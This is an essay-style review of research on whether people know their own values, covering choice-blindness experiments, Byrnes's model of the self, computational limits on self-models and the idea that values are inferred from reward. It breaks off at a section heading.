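Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson extended the argument in 1977 from people's attitudes to their reasons. In one of their studies, shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but they gave reasons like the knit, and nearly all denied that position had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little access to the processes behind their judgements, and that they explain their choices with common theories about why anyone would choose as they did, such as that shoppers prefer better stockings.

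The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds that people know their own beliefs and decisions through the same mindreading faculty they use on others. In his view, the faculty has to interpret sensory evidence in both cases. A person has more evidence about herself, because she also has her inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings. She may therefore know herself better than other people do, even though her access to her mind is of the same kind as theirs.

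### Whether people know more than an observer

If people knew their own reasons only from their outward behaviour, an observer who saw the same behaviour should know them equally well. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between hypothetical rental homes, each described in a table by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. It was 0.57 in a third study, where people chose between real films and then had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. The researchers also described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists,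 who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three guessed as high as 0.80.

Other participants saw all of one person's choices and tried to work out the weights, with a bonus for accuracy. Their estimates had an average correlation of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below those of the people who had made the choices. The people who had made the choices knew less about how they had combined the attributes, for example whether they had given equal weight to every attribute they considered. Between 35 and 47 per cent described their method correctly, compared with the 17 per cent expected from guessing.

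Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most likely source of people's advantage over observers, but they don't consider it proven. People might instead have relied on memories of earlier choices, or on theories about themselves that strangers lacked. However, those with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers of a similar age and background to the chooser did no better than other observers. A more decisive test would be to change how people choose, by subtle means they couldn't have predicted, and see whether they report the change.

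These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people can learn what they want only by observing their own behaviour, as an outsider would. They are compatible with Carruthers's view, because someone who thinks "that kitchen is awful" while choosing has evidence that no observer can see. The conditions also favoured self-knowledge, since participants had a table listing every attribute and instructions to pay attention to how they were choosing. The shoppers had no such list, and few would have thought of position as a reason to prefer one pair of stockings to another. People may know quite well how much weight they gave to what they deliberately considered, and still miss influences they never thought about.

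Studies of confidence provide further evidence of self-knowledge. *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making* points out that studies of how well people monitor their own decisions have almost always used tasks with a correct answer. A preference between snacks has no correct answer, so researchers check whether confidence goes with consistency. In 2013 Benedetto De Martino and colleagues asked people to choose between snacks, rate their confidence and say how much they would pay for each snack. The choices agreed with the prices more often when people were confident. *Value certainty and choice confidence are multidimensional constructs that guide decision-making* reports that people can also judge how certain they are about single attributes of a snack. Certainty about a snack's pleasantness affected their choices more than certainty about its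 nutritional value, and pleasantness itself also mattered more to them. None of this rules out inference, since a person could judge her confidence partly from how long she hesitated, which an observer could also measure.

### Reasons for choices people never made

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complain that no experimental programme had continued the work in Nisbett and Wilson's article, although it is one of the most cited in its field. They offer to fill this gap with their own experiments on choice blindness, which is people's failure to notice that they have received an option they did not choose.

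*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reported the original experiment, which used photographs of women's faces. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, 120 participants looked at 15 pairs and chose the more attractive face in each. Some had two seconds per pair, some five, and some as long as they liked. After six of the choices, the experimenter handed participants a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of those six cases, he used sleight of hand to give them the one they had rejected.

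Participants pointed out the swap only 13 per cent of the time. Usually they explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. These explanations were as detailed, emotional and confident as those for choices they had really made. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* likewise notes that comparisons of the wording found no significant difference between the two kinds of explanation on measures such as certainty and complexity.

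Later experiments moved from slight preferences, such as which of two strangers' faces is more attractive, to moral and political attitudes. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave about 160 people a paper survey of moral principles and current controversies. They used a trick with the paper to reverse two of each person's answers before the participants discussed them. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69 per cent missed at least one. Many then argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said moments earlier.

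In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues surveyed about 160 people during a Swedish general election on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. They then altered people's answers so that their overall score put them in the other camp. Participants noticed no more than 22 per cent of the altered answers, and 92 per cent of participants accepted the false score as their own.

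Researchers have since found choice blindness with voices, textures, tastes and smells. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that 87 adolescents pointed out about 10 per cent of swaps at the time, but more than half said afterwards that they had noticed. Younger children, who chose between toys, pointed out the swap about half the time. Either the adolescents had kept quiet about what they saw, or some of them wrongly believed they had noticed once they knew about the trick.

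### Memory and politeness

Participants may have forgotten which face they chose. Photographs of strangers are hard to remember, and someone who isn't sure which one she picked can reasonably trust the experimenter. In that case the experiments show a lapse of memory, and she may have had a real preference when she chose. But forgetting doesn't explain why people then gave confident reasons for a choice they couldn't remember.

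False feedback can also distort people's memory of their original answers. *Self-delivered misinformation* describes an experiment in which people answered a questionnaire, were shown their answers with some altered, and later tried to recall what they had originally said. When they had not noticed an alteration, they recalled an answer shifted towards the altered one 68 per cent of the time. They misremembered unaltered answers only 19 per cent of the time.

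Participants might instead have noticed the swap and been too polite to mention it. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the original experiment had ruled this out. But in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) found that many people notice and say nothing. They asked 41 adults to pick the better of two colour photographs on a computer, 30 times, and showed them the wrong picture eight times. The participants objected to 56 per cent of the swaps. At the end, they were unexpectedly asked to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet, and they identified 83 per cent of those they had let pass. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, had also widened at swaps they didn't mention.

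Of the ten participants who never objected to the wrong pictures, nine later said they had thought the pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the pictures on the screen. So some people who seem to be sincerely deceiving themselves may just be going along with an odd task.

A second experiment by Grassi and colleagues, which showed black-and-white faces to 23 people, gave less clear results. Participants identified only 29 per cent of the swaps they had let pass, though this was still well above the 9 per cent of other pairs they wrongly picked out. In both experiments they objected more than half the time, compared with 13 per cent in the original study, so a computer may not produce the same effect as a conjuring trick. Grassi and colleagues say their findings may not fully apply to face-to-face experiments, but they see no reason why people there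 would not also keep quiet. Probably some of the original participants were fooled and others were not, but nobody knows the proportions.

People notice swaps more often when they care about the choice. In one study that Grassi and colleagues cite, children noticed about 85 per cent of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate. This fits Bem's theory, in which people infer their own feelings mainly when those feelings are weak. It also means the experiments provide little evidence about strongly held values.

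### Whether choosing changes what people want

If people infer their preferences from their choices, choosing something should change how much they later say they like it. Psychologists long thought they had shown this with the free-choice paradigm, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. Participants rate some items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. They usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Festinger would say that this change relieves the discomfort of giving something up, while Bem would say that people infer what they like from their own choice.

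In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the ratings would spread apart in this way even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a woman's true liking is 6 for a red mug and 4 for a blue one, but each rating she gives is randomly one point too high or one point too low. She will rate the mugs equally only when she gives both a 5. If she then chooses between them by her true liking, she takes the red mug, revealing a preference that her equal ratings had hidden. When she rates them again, her ratings will average 6 and 4. The gap has grown from 0 to an average of 2, although her liking for each mug hasn't changed.

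Researchers can correct for this by asking a comparison group to rate everything twice before choosing. The choice can't have affected either of this group's ratings, so only the extra spread in the usual procedure is evidence that choosing changes preferences. Chen and Risen found that ratings spread apart even in such a group. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) objected that researchers were still publishing studies without dealing with the problem.

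*Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose* proposes that people work out what they like while making a difficult decision. A real change in preference may therefore help to produce the choice, rather than come from justifying it afterwards. Someone torn between two flats, for example, may picture her mornings in each and realise how much she minds a dark kitchen. This is quite close to the mentalist's picture of a person who learns about her own preferences by thinking, although she may also be forming them as she goes.

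Choice-blindness experiments avoid Chen and Risen's problem because participants are given the option they rejected as if they had chosen it. If their liking were fixed, their original choice would be a reason to expect them to make the same choice again. In 2014 Johansson and colleagues reported that people who had received a rejected face as their choice became more likely to choose it when the same pair came up again. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) also describes evidence that people's preference for the swapped-in option rises within seconds. These results also call for some caution, because people who don't notice a swap may have had little preference to begin with, and they would sometimes choose differently the next time in any case.

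Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) produced the opposite mistake in *The right face at the wrong place*. Their participants received the face they wanted, but through a movement that didn't match the one they had intended. Many rejected it with great confidence, and this false rejection changed their later preferences. People's beliefs about what they had chosen thus affected their preferences even when those beliefs were wrong.

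The political evidence is mixed. In the Swedish study, about half of the participants became willing to consider voting for the other coalition. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues reported in 2018 that false feedback could shift political attitudes for up to a week, and that the shift was larger when people had explained the altered answers. *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback made Democrats and Republicans see themselves as more open to the other side's candidate, at least temporarily. It proposes, much as Bem did, that people look at their survey answers and infer the reasons behind them. But *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, a study in Argentina, found no change in voting intentions. Its participants were less confident about altered answers even when they had not noticed the alteration, which suggests that some trace of their original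 opinion remained.

### How a brain could learn the idea of wanting

Bem and Carruthers take for granted that people have the idea of wanting and ask how they apply it to themselves. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain, has suggested where the idea comes from. In *The Active Self* (2024), part of his series on intuitive self-models, he assumes that the cortex continually builds models to predict what will happen next. A rock in the hand soon becomes predictable. Static on a television screen is unpredictable, but it doesn't matter, so people stop attending to it. A live mouse keeps doing things that are both surprising and worth watching. The best model of a mouse describes its habits and predicts that it will keep surprising people.

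Byrnes thinks people come to treat this surprisingness as a property of the mouse, much as they treat funniness as a property of a joke. He calls the property "vitalistic force". People also attribute it to one another, to cartoon characters and to machines that seem alive.

Some things act unpredictably but have predictable results. Someone watching a man with a cup of coffee can't foresee every movement of his hand, but she would be surprised if he never took a sip. The brain learns this as a general pattern, and when X acts unpredictably but tends to bring about Y, people say that X wants Y. The walker on the grid fits this pattern because his destination was easier to predict than his moves.

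According to Byrnes, a toddler who has learned this pattern from people and animals then finds it in her own thoughts. The thought of a biscuit comes up with positive valence, which sets off planning. She can't predict which plan will occur to her, but she can predict that her plans will tend to end in a biscuit. Her brain explains this by positing something inside her that wants the biscuit. Byrnes calls this imagined source of decisions the Active Self. It is what people have in mind when they say they did something of their own free will.

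On this account, people apply one model to both others and themselves because they find the same regularity in both, so they don't need an ability that evolved for dealing with rivals. The account also explains why people could know more about themselves than observers do, since only they can notice their own thoughts. Byrnes argues for it mainly by showing how much it would explain, and he presents no experiment testing whether toddlers learn the idea in this order.

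Byrnes denies that the Active Self corresponds to anything in the brain. In the intuitive picture, nothing causes the Active Self's desires, so a causal explanation of them can feel like a threat. *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, the last part of the series, gives the example of a person who learns that she wants food because a hormone from her empty stomach is acting on her brain. She may feel that she doesn't really want food and that the hormone is controlling her. Byrnes thinks a sense of honour or justice depends on brain cells that work in a fundamentally similar way.

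However, Byrnes doesn't deny that people have motives. When someone says "I want to be inside", he thinks that thoughts of herself being inside tend to have positive valence in that situation, and that these thoughts lead her to go in. A mentalist could call this pattern a desire, so Byrnes disagrees with mentalists mainly about whether a separate self has the desire.

### Why people own some motives and disown others

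The same brain produces a resolution to stop smoking and a craving for a cigarette, but people usually call the first their desire and the second an urge. Byrnes explains this by distinguishing the thought of an action, X, from the thought of oneself doing it, S(X). One can be appealing while the other is unappealing.

Suppose a man who is trying to stop smoking remembers a cigarette at the bottom of his father's bag. The thought of smoking is attractive, so a plan occurs to him. He empties the bag, takes the cigarette and puts everything back. Later he may say that he did it unthinkingly, although it took several steps and some foresight. He never thought about himself as a man getting a cigarette, and he would have disliked that thought. Conversely, someone might like the thought of herself as a person who takes ice-cold showers, but can't bring herself to step in.

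This difference limits what people can observe about their own motives. When the man notices that he is planning to get the cigarette, S(X) comes to mind, its negative valence makes the plan less attractive, and he tends to stop planning. So he can watch himself want something for long only if he is comfortable with wanting it. Byrnes compares this to the light in a refrigerator, which is on whenever anyone looks. People conclude that the Active Self wants whatever they can watch themselves plan, and when they act against those plans, they blame an outside force. For example, someone who plans not to scratch an itch and then scratches it says that the urge was too strong.

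Byrnes believes that people honestly infer what they want from the planning they observe in themselves. He used to favor a simpler explanation, that people disown whatever makes them look bad, and he grants that the two explanations mostly lead to the same predictions. He thinks his current one better fits the tired person who says he doesn't care about being his best self and is going to bed. That person accepts an unflattering motive as his own, though one example isn't enough to decide between the explanations.

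An observer who assumes that people are noisily rational will infer that the smoker wants to smoke, whereas the smoker infers that he wants to stop. If Byrnes is right, the observer doesn't see how the smoker feels about being one, and the smoker tends to overlook the planning that led him to smoke. Asking people what they want would therefore miss some of the motives that most reliably drive their behaviour, and watching them would not show which motives they endorse.

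### When a self-description becomes a cause

Gordon Worley, who writes about AI alignment, argues that preferences come causally after decisions, the reverse of the usual view. He thinks some process in the brain, probably based on valence, produces a person's decisions, and her preferences are statistical regularities in those decisions. Her preferences can therefore predict what she decides without causing it. He points out that animals make decisions even if they know little about themselves. He grants that his view resembles revealed preference theory, but unlike the behaviourists he wants to study the process that produces the choices.

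One reader objected that "after" is the wrong word, because a regularity describes many decisions at a higher level. It neither causes a particular decision nor follows it, just as a wet climate neither causes nor follows a particular shower. Worley conceded that this was probably correct. But Worley also allows that once someone has noticed a preference in herself, knowing about it can influence what she decides next.

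In *Rationalization is Rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman argues that even an invented reason can be useful in this way. He defines rationalisation as acting first and then making up the beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible. Bem's husband might discover a liking for brown bread that he already had, whereas in Cushman's cases the person invents the belief or desire after acting. Her explanation is therefore false, but she may then adopt that belief or desire and reason from it.

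Cushman thinks inventing reasons for our actions is useful because habits, instincts and social norms often contain information that we can't put into words. Suppose a woman habitually avoids a certain street at night because of bad experiences she has since forgotten. When a friend asks why, she says that the street is dangerous. This belief didn't cause her habit, but now she can use it to advise the friend or to decide where to rent a flat. Whether an invented reason helps depends on the habit. If she had merely got used to another route while the street was closed for repairs, her advice would be bad. In the choice-blindness experiments, people explained choices they hadn't made, so the reasons they invented contained no information about their own habits or instincts.

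Byrnes thinks a self-model affects conduct less than people expect, though how much it does is uncertain. He mentions people who report that, after long meditation, they no longer have any sense of making decisions. Many of them still energetically write books or pursue academic careers, though one would expect them to lie in bed all day if the Active Self were the source of motivation. But he allows that a self-model can change which ideas come to mind together. In his example, the thought of driving to the beach is attractive until it brings up the thought of traffic. A person's self-model could similarly discourage her from a plan by bringing up the thought that she isn't the kind of person who does such things.

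Alexander similarly argues in *Practically-A-Book Review*, his discussion of Byrnes's series, that a man on stage who falsely believes a hypnotist controls his body is more likely to behave as if the hypnotist did. The belief gives him a reason to expect that he will obey. It also lets him dance foolishly without feeling undignified, because he doesn't think of the dancing as his own doing.

In such cases, a person's self-model, her view of what she wants, can change what she does next, even if it wrongly explains what she did before. The blue-shooting robot's side module, by contrast, could only comment on the robot's behaviour. A model-based theorist can still deny that the person's self-model corresponds to whatever produced her earlier behaviour.

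This also makes self-reports harder to interpret. Suppose a survey leads a voter to believe, wrongly, that she favours a higher petrol tax, and she later votes for one. Her description of herself was false when she first accepted it, but it has become partly true. Someone who finds that her stated opinion predicts her vote can't tell from this alone whether she already had the preference or acquired it by reporting it.

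## Whether limited computation forces a simplified self-model

The self-models that Bem and Byrnes describe are far simpler than the brains that contain them, and perhaps they have to be. A finite system cannot hold a complete, separate copy of itself and still have room to do anything else. Simulating itself in full would also take at least as long as acting. A self-model that predicts the system's actions in advance must therefore leave things out, and a handful of values might be what remains.

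### Room for a copy

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his mind because he is outside it. Emmy is part of the world she acts on and smaller than it, so she can't store an accurate, detailed model of it. Any model she builds must also include her.

An agent's limited memory limits how completely it can model itself. Suppose an agent has 1,000 bits of memory and uses 200 of them to record its own state. The whole memory could be in any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, but the record can distinguish only 2²⁰⁰. The record can be complete only if the contents of the other 800 bits can always be worked out from those 200, in which case the 800 add no information.

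This rules out a full record of the agent's memory, unless most of that memory is redundant, but it doesn't rule out a full description of the agent's rules. *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (2016) uses the recursion theorem, a standard result about computer programs, to prove that a deterministic system capable of universal computation can contain a complete theory of itself. For example, programmers write short programs that print their own source code. The side module of Alexander's blue-shooting robot could easily store the robot's program too, and it models the robot wrongly only because it cannot read that program.

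A person may not need a separate copy of her decision-making process either. If she is asked what she would order at a certain restaurant, she can imagine the menu and notice what appeals to her. She is then using that process as a model of itself.

### Time to run it

Fully rehearsing a decision in this way takes at least as long as making it. Lloyd (2013) proves a more general limit in *A Turing test for free will*. He treats decision-makers as computer programs that answer yes-or-no questions within a time limit, and he counts a failure to answer in time as a no. Each program has a number, which can also be used as a question.

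Suppose some method could predict how any program will answer any yes-or-no question, within the same time limit as the program itself. Someone could then number the programs and write a contrary one that, given question *k*, uses the method to predict how program *k* will answer question *k*, and gives the opposite answer. The contrary program has a number too. When it receives that number as its question, it predicts its own answer and gives the opposite, so the prediction is wrong. Any general method that is always right must therefore sometimes take longer than the decision it predicts.

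Lloyd also claims that predicting people's decisions takes at least as much computation *on average* as making them. His proof shows only that some decisions are this hard to predict, and its example is a program built to defeat prediction. If a man studies the menu for ten minutes and always orders the lasagne, his wife can predict his order in a second. Lloyd accepts that many decisions are predictable, and that imperfect methods of prediction can become more accurate.

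A person can also think through a choice in advance, such as tomorrow's lunch, if she knows what will be on offer and how hungry she will be. But she can't do this for every lunch she might ever face.

The time limit mainly restricts what people can know about themselves. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) points out that Alice can still predict Bob if she has only slightly more computing power than he has. An observer with a much faster computer would not have to describe Bob in terms of his values, though she might still find it convenient to do so.

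Demski and Garrabrant describe a different difficulty with perfect self-knowledge. Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill, and is certain that it will take the five. If it calculates each option's value from the probability of the outcome given the action, it must divide zero by zero to evaluate taking the ten. An agent that is unsure what it will do avoids this problem. This is a reason for agents to stay uncertain about their next choice while deliberating, but not a reason to simplify their self-models.

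These arguments establish that no agent can have a separate self-model that records its whole state, or a method that always predicts its decisions correctly before it makes them. They leave open how much a self-model must omit and what it should keep.

### Accuracy and length

Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, deals with compression that loses information. The rate is the number of bits stored per item, and the distortion is the average error when someone reconstructs the original from them. *The evolution of lossy compression* defines the rate–distortion function R(D) as the lowest rate that can achieve a given average distortion D:

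R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all p(x̂ | x) for which E[d(x, x̂)] ≤ D.

Here X is the original, X̂ is the reconstruction, and d(x, x̂) is the penalty for reconstructing x as x̂. The mutual information I(X; X̂) is the number of bits the reconstruction gives about the original. *Optimal forgetting*, which applies the theory to human memory, emphasises that the best encoding depends on how much memory is available.

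Suppose a woman says yes or no to a thousand foods. A list of her answers takes 1,000 bits. Alternatively, one could store three weights of 10 bits each, for how much sweetness, salt and fat count for or against a food, and use them to predict her answers. Suppose the weights predict 85 per cent of her answers correctly. To recover the full list, one also has to say which 150 predictions are wrong, which takes about

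1,000 · (−0.15 log₂ 0.15 − 0.85 log₂ 0.85) ≈ 610 bits.

That makes 640 bits in all. If the mistakes don't matter, the 30 bits are enough. The table adds two alternatives, using invented numbers for a version with ten weights.

| Description | Length in bits | Correct answers | Length with all errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A coin toss for each food | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
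| Three weights | 30 | 850 | 640 |
| Ten weights | 100 | 870 | 657 |

For a complete record, three weights are better than ten. As a rough guide to what she will eat, ten weights avoid 20 more mistakes than three but take 70 more bits, or 3.5 bits per mistake avoided. Whether the extra bits are worthwhile depends on how scarce memory is and how much harm a mistake does. These figures leave out the bits needed once to describe how each food tastes and how to combine the weights.

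Such a short description does not always exist. If her answers were as random as coin tosses, R(0.15) would be 1 − 0.61 = 0.39 bits per answer, so 85 per cent accuracy would take at least 390 bits. The weights take only 30 bits because her answers follow a pattern. On Wentworth and Lorell's account, values likewise depend on a pattern in a person's reward signals.

Mistakes also do not all have to count equally. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning With Limited Cognitive Load* measures distortion by how much worse the chosen action is expected to turn out than the best one. By that measure, forgetting a peanut allergy is worse than many wrong guesses about crisps. A self-model that a person uses to plan meals should therefore keep different variables from one she uses to explain herself to her friends.

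### How people simplify a maze

Experiments on planning show that people do make trade-offs of this kind, at least about the world around them. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, asked 161 people to steer a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven movable obstacles as well as fixed walls. Their model assumes that people plan with only some of the obstacles in mind. It scores each possible selection *c* by

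VOR(*c*) = U(π_*c*) − |*c*|,

where π_*c* is the plan a person would make if only those obstacles existed, U is how well that plan works in the real maze, and |*c*| is the number of obstacles selected. The best selection includes whatever would spoil the plan if she ignored it, and nothing else.

After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle, and they tended to give higher ratings to obstacles that the model selected. In a harder test, 78 people had to say which of two obstacles had been in the maze they had just completed. Some of these obstacles were far from the best route but important for choosing it, and the model again predicted what people remembered.

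Memory might instead reflect what people had looked at or passed on the way. So Ho and colleagues had 88 other people view the same patterns for the same length of time without planning, and another 80 follow a previous participant's route by collecting crumbs. Even after allowing for what these groups remembered, the model's predictions helped explain the memories of the people who had planned.

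Scoring a selection of obstacles exactly requires knowing how the plan would turn out with every obstacle included, which takes more work than planning with all of them from the start. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in a later account of how people find the simplification. Its model starts from a nearly empty map, traces an imagined path, adds an obstacle when the path is about to hit it, and gradually drops obstacles it hasn't needed for a while.

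They reanalysed all nine earlier experiments. On one memory test, the two models performed almost equally well, with the just-in-time model correlating with people's answers at 0.95 and the older model at 0.93. The difference was larger in two experiments where the obstacles were hidden and people uncovered them with a mouse as they planned. The just-in-time model's correlations were 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the older model. In simulated mazes, the just-in-time model also stored fewer obstacles in memory on average.

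If people simplify themselves in the same way, they may put together a summary of their values when a question comes up, from whatever seems relevant at the time, rather than carry a fixed one. But the comparison is loose, because in most of these experiments people could look at the maze whenever they wanted, and nobody can inspect their own brain like that.

### How people simplify what they do

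Research on policy compression is more directly relevant to self-models, because it concerns the rules, or policies, people follow in choosing their own actions. A policy's complexity is the mutual information between situation and action, which measures how much the action depends on the situation. It is zero if the person always does the same thing, and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits if there are three equally common situations and the person takes a different action in each.

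Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, give the policy that earns the most reward within a limit on complexity:

π(*a* | *s*) ∝ exp(β · Q(*s*, *a*) + log P(*a*)).

Q(*s*, *a*) is the expected reward for action *a* in situation *s*, and P(*a*) is how often the person takes that action overall. Without the last term, the formula describes the noisily rational planner. The last term makes the person more likely to choose actions they usually take. A tighter limit on computation makes β smaller, so the choice depends more on what the person usually does.

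Lai and Gershman tested this with 200 people online, who learned which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. In one task, one key was correct for all three pictures, but two of the pictures each had another key that was just as good. People preferred the shared key for those two pictures, although it earned them nothing extra. The effects were modest (0.31 and 0.34 standard deviations), but the standard reinforcement-learning model they used for comparison does not predict this preference. In another task, shortening the time to answer from two seconds to one made people's policies simpler and reduced their earnings, each by about half a standard deviation.

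### Networks that learn to predict themselves

So far the self-model has adapted to the system that contains it, but the system might also adapt to the self-model. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained artificial neural networks to classify handwritten digits, small photographs and film reviews. Some networks also had to predict the activity of their own inner units. Training minimised a combined error,

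L = w_c · L_c + (w_s / *n*) · Σ (â_i − a_i)²,

where L_c is the error in classification, a_i is the activity of unit *i*, â_i is the network's prediction of it, *n* is the number of units, and the weights w_c and w_s set the importance of each task. Both a_i and â_i depend on the network's connections. Training can therefore reduce the error by improving the predictions or by making the activity easier to predict.

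The researchers trained each version ten times and measured its complexity in two ways: the spread of the connection strengths in the last layer, and an estimate of how many effective dimensions the network uses. Both measures were generally lower in networks that predicted themselves, and the second usually fell further as self-prediction became more important. Accuracy mostly stayed the same or dropped slightly, though it rose a little for film reviews. The two smallest digit networks failed to learn the digits when the researchers gave self-prediction too much importance.

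Premakumar and colleagues conclude that learning to model oneself partly means becoming easier to model. But they compared their networks only with ones that had no additional task, so an additional task other than self-modelling might also have simplified them. The networks also predicted their activity while producing it, so they didn't have to predict a decision in advance. They predicted the activity of individual units, and nothing in that activity resembled a goal.

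*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) proposes that networks instead learn to predict how their performance would change if someone altered part of their internal structure. Such a self-model would represent causes, so it would be closer to what a mentalist means by self-knowledge, although it need not represent goals.

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano, one of Premakumar's co-authors, has long argued that the brain has a simplified model of its own attention. He calls it the attention schema, by analogy with the body schema, the brain's model of the body. On his theory, the schema leaves out the neurons and signals that make attention work, so people describe their awareness as something non-physical inside them. Byrnes explains the Active Self in a similar way.

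Premakumar and colleagues cite evidence that people use overlapping brain systems to model their own attention and other people's. They also report that an attention schema helped single artificial agents only modestly, but greatly improved their performance when they had to cooperate. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) suggests that an agent trained to predict its own attention may also become better at predicting the attention of others.

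The parallel with attention gives only limited support to the model-based account of values. Attention is a real process in the brain, even if people picture it crudely. A mentalist could accept that self-models simplify values but still hold that values, like attention, exist outside the model.

### Whether the compact variables are values

A short self-model could also consist of something other than values. The rule "no meat" might predict as many of the thousand food choices as the three taste weights do, and take fewer bits to state. The model could instead describe a habit of ordering what she had last time, her role as a guest who eats what the host serves, or a trait such as fussiness. Even the taste weights need not be values, because they predict the same choices whether she cares about sweetness or reaches for sweet things by reflex.

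The results on policy compression favour habits. When Lai and Gershman's participants had less time, their choice of key depended less on the picture they saw and more on which key they usually pressed.

The best reason to expect goals in a simplified self-model is that one goal predicts many different means when circumstances change, as the walker on the grid illustrated. Suppose a man wants to get home before his daughter's bedtime. He usually takes the bus, but he cycles when the drivers are on strike and leaves before the end when a meeting overruns. A list of habits would need a separate entry for each of these situations, and would have none for a situation he has never been in. The goal covers them all, as long as the model also includes facts about buses and bicycles, which he needs anyway.

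Predicting from goals saves memory but takes more time. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) compares a habit to a table in which the brain has stored the value of each action. The table is quick to use but slow to change. Planning adapts at once to new information, but it requires a search through possible consequences. A self-model that predicts from goals has to do some of that search, even though saving time was one reason to simplify it. Limited computation alone therefore doesn't decide between goals and habits, since scarce memory favours goals and scarce time favours habits.

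Attributing a goal to an animal or person also leads to wrong predictions when the behaviour no longer depends on that goal. Gershman and colleagues describe an experiment by Adams, who trained rats to press a lever for food and then made the food unattractive by pairing it with illness. Rats with moderate training stopped pressing, but rats with extensive training continued. Assuming that the rats press because they want the food predicts the behaviour of both groups until the food is paired with illness, but afterwards it fails for the extensively trained rats. *Creature of Habit* similarly describes human habits as behaviour that a goal may have started but is no longer needed to guide.

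People don't allow enough for habit when they predict what others will do. Gershman and colleagues showed 264 adults a map on which someone took the shortest way home from work, either twice or eight times. When a shortcut then opened, 94 per cent of those who had seen two trips expected the person to take it, as did 86 per cent of those who had seen eight. Real travellers may be much less flexible. In an earlier study with virtual mazes, most people who had repeated a route nine times overlooked half of the shortcuts that later became available. Gershman's participants did know about habits. When they learned that the person had stayed on the old route, 43 per cent of the two-trip group and 57 per cent of the eight-trip group explained it with words like "habit" or "routine".

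Goals also lose their advantage when they change with the setting. If a man wants quiet at home, applause at work and victory at tennis, his self-model needs an entry for each place, just as a list of habits would. Rules and roles can also cover new situations just as well as goals do. Someone who follows a rule never to lie will tell the truth to people she hasn't met. A passenger can predict from a bus driver's role that the driver will stop at the next stop, without knowing what the driver cares about. Similarly, people once predicted one another's behaviour by talking about souls.

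Research on habits suggests that planning tends to control behaviour when a situation is new and habit takes over with practice, so goals should predict behaviour best in new situations. These are also where a person most needs to predict herself, because in familiar ones she can expect to do what she did before. This is a good reason to include goals in a self-model, but it complicates the expectation that values will predict well in familiar cases and badly in unfamiliar ones. For people with strong habits, goals may predict behaviour worst when one thing changes in a familiar routine, such as when a new shortcut opens on a commute. Gershman and colleagues asked people only about someone else's commute. Asking commuters to predict their own route before a shortcut opens, and then recording which way they go, would show whether they overestimate their own flexibility too.

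## Values as a hidden variable inferred from reward

A self-model that predicts from goals needs a source for those goals. Bem thought people infer them from their own behaviour, and Byrnes thinks people notice where their plans tend to lead. In two posts from 2024, Wentworth and Lorell proposed that people infer their values from reward signals, such as pleasure at a taste or disgust at a thought. On this view, values are hidden variables, and each reward signal is evidence about them.

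### Learning about one's own values

The first post starts from how people talk about what they want. Someone might say that she thought she wanted a thing until she tried it, or that she spent years on an ambition she now attributes to a social script. Wentworth and Lorell take such remarks at face value, as reports of corrected beliefs. A simple learning system can change its behaviour without representing anything, whereas a person seems to have a model of her values and to revise it when she gets new evidence.

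People can't learn what to value from facts about the outside world, so it is not obvious what could serve as evidence about their values. The role of reward is also puzzling, because rewards clearly shape what people come to want, yet most people would deny that they value the rewards themselves. Wentworth and Lorell solve both puzzles by treating reward as the evidence. It is evidence only about what a person does value, not about what she should value.

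People also say that music used to be the centre of their lives but no longer is. One reader pointed out that this describes a change in values, not a mistake about them. Wentworth and Lorell accept that the habit of learning about values does not prove that there are any. They give the example of a program built to believe it lives in the Game of Life but which receives its input from a webcam. The program will try to locate gliders (small patterns that travel across the grid), although there are none in front of the camera.

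### Disgust at ant larvae

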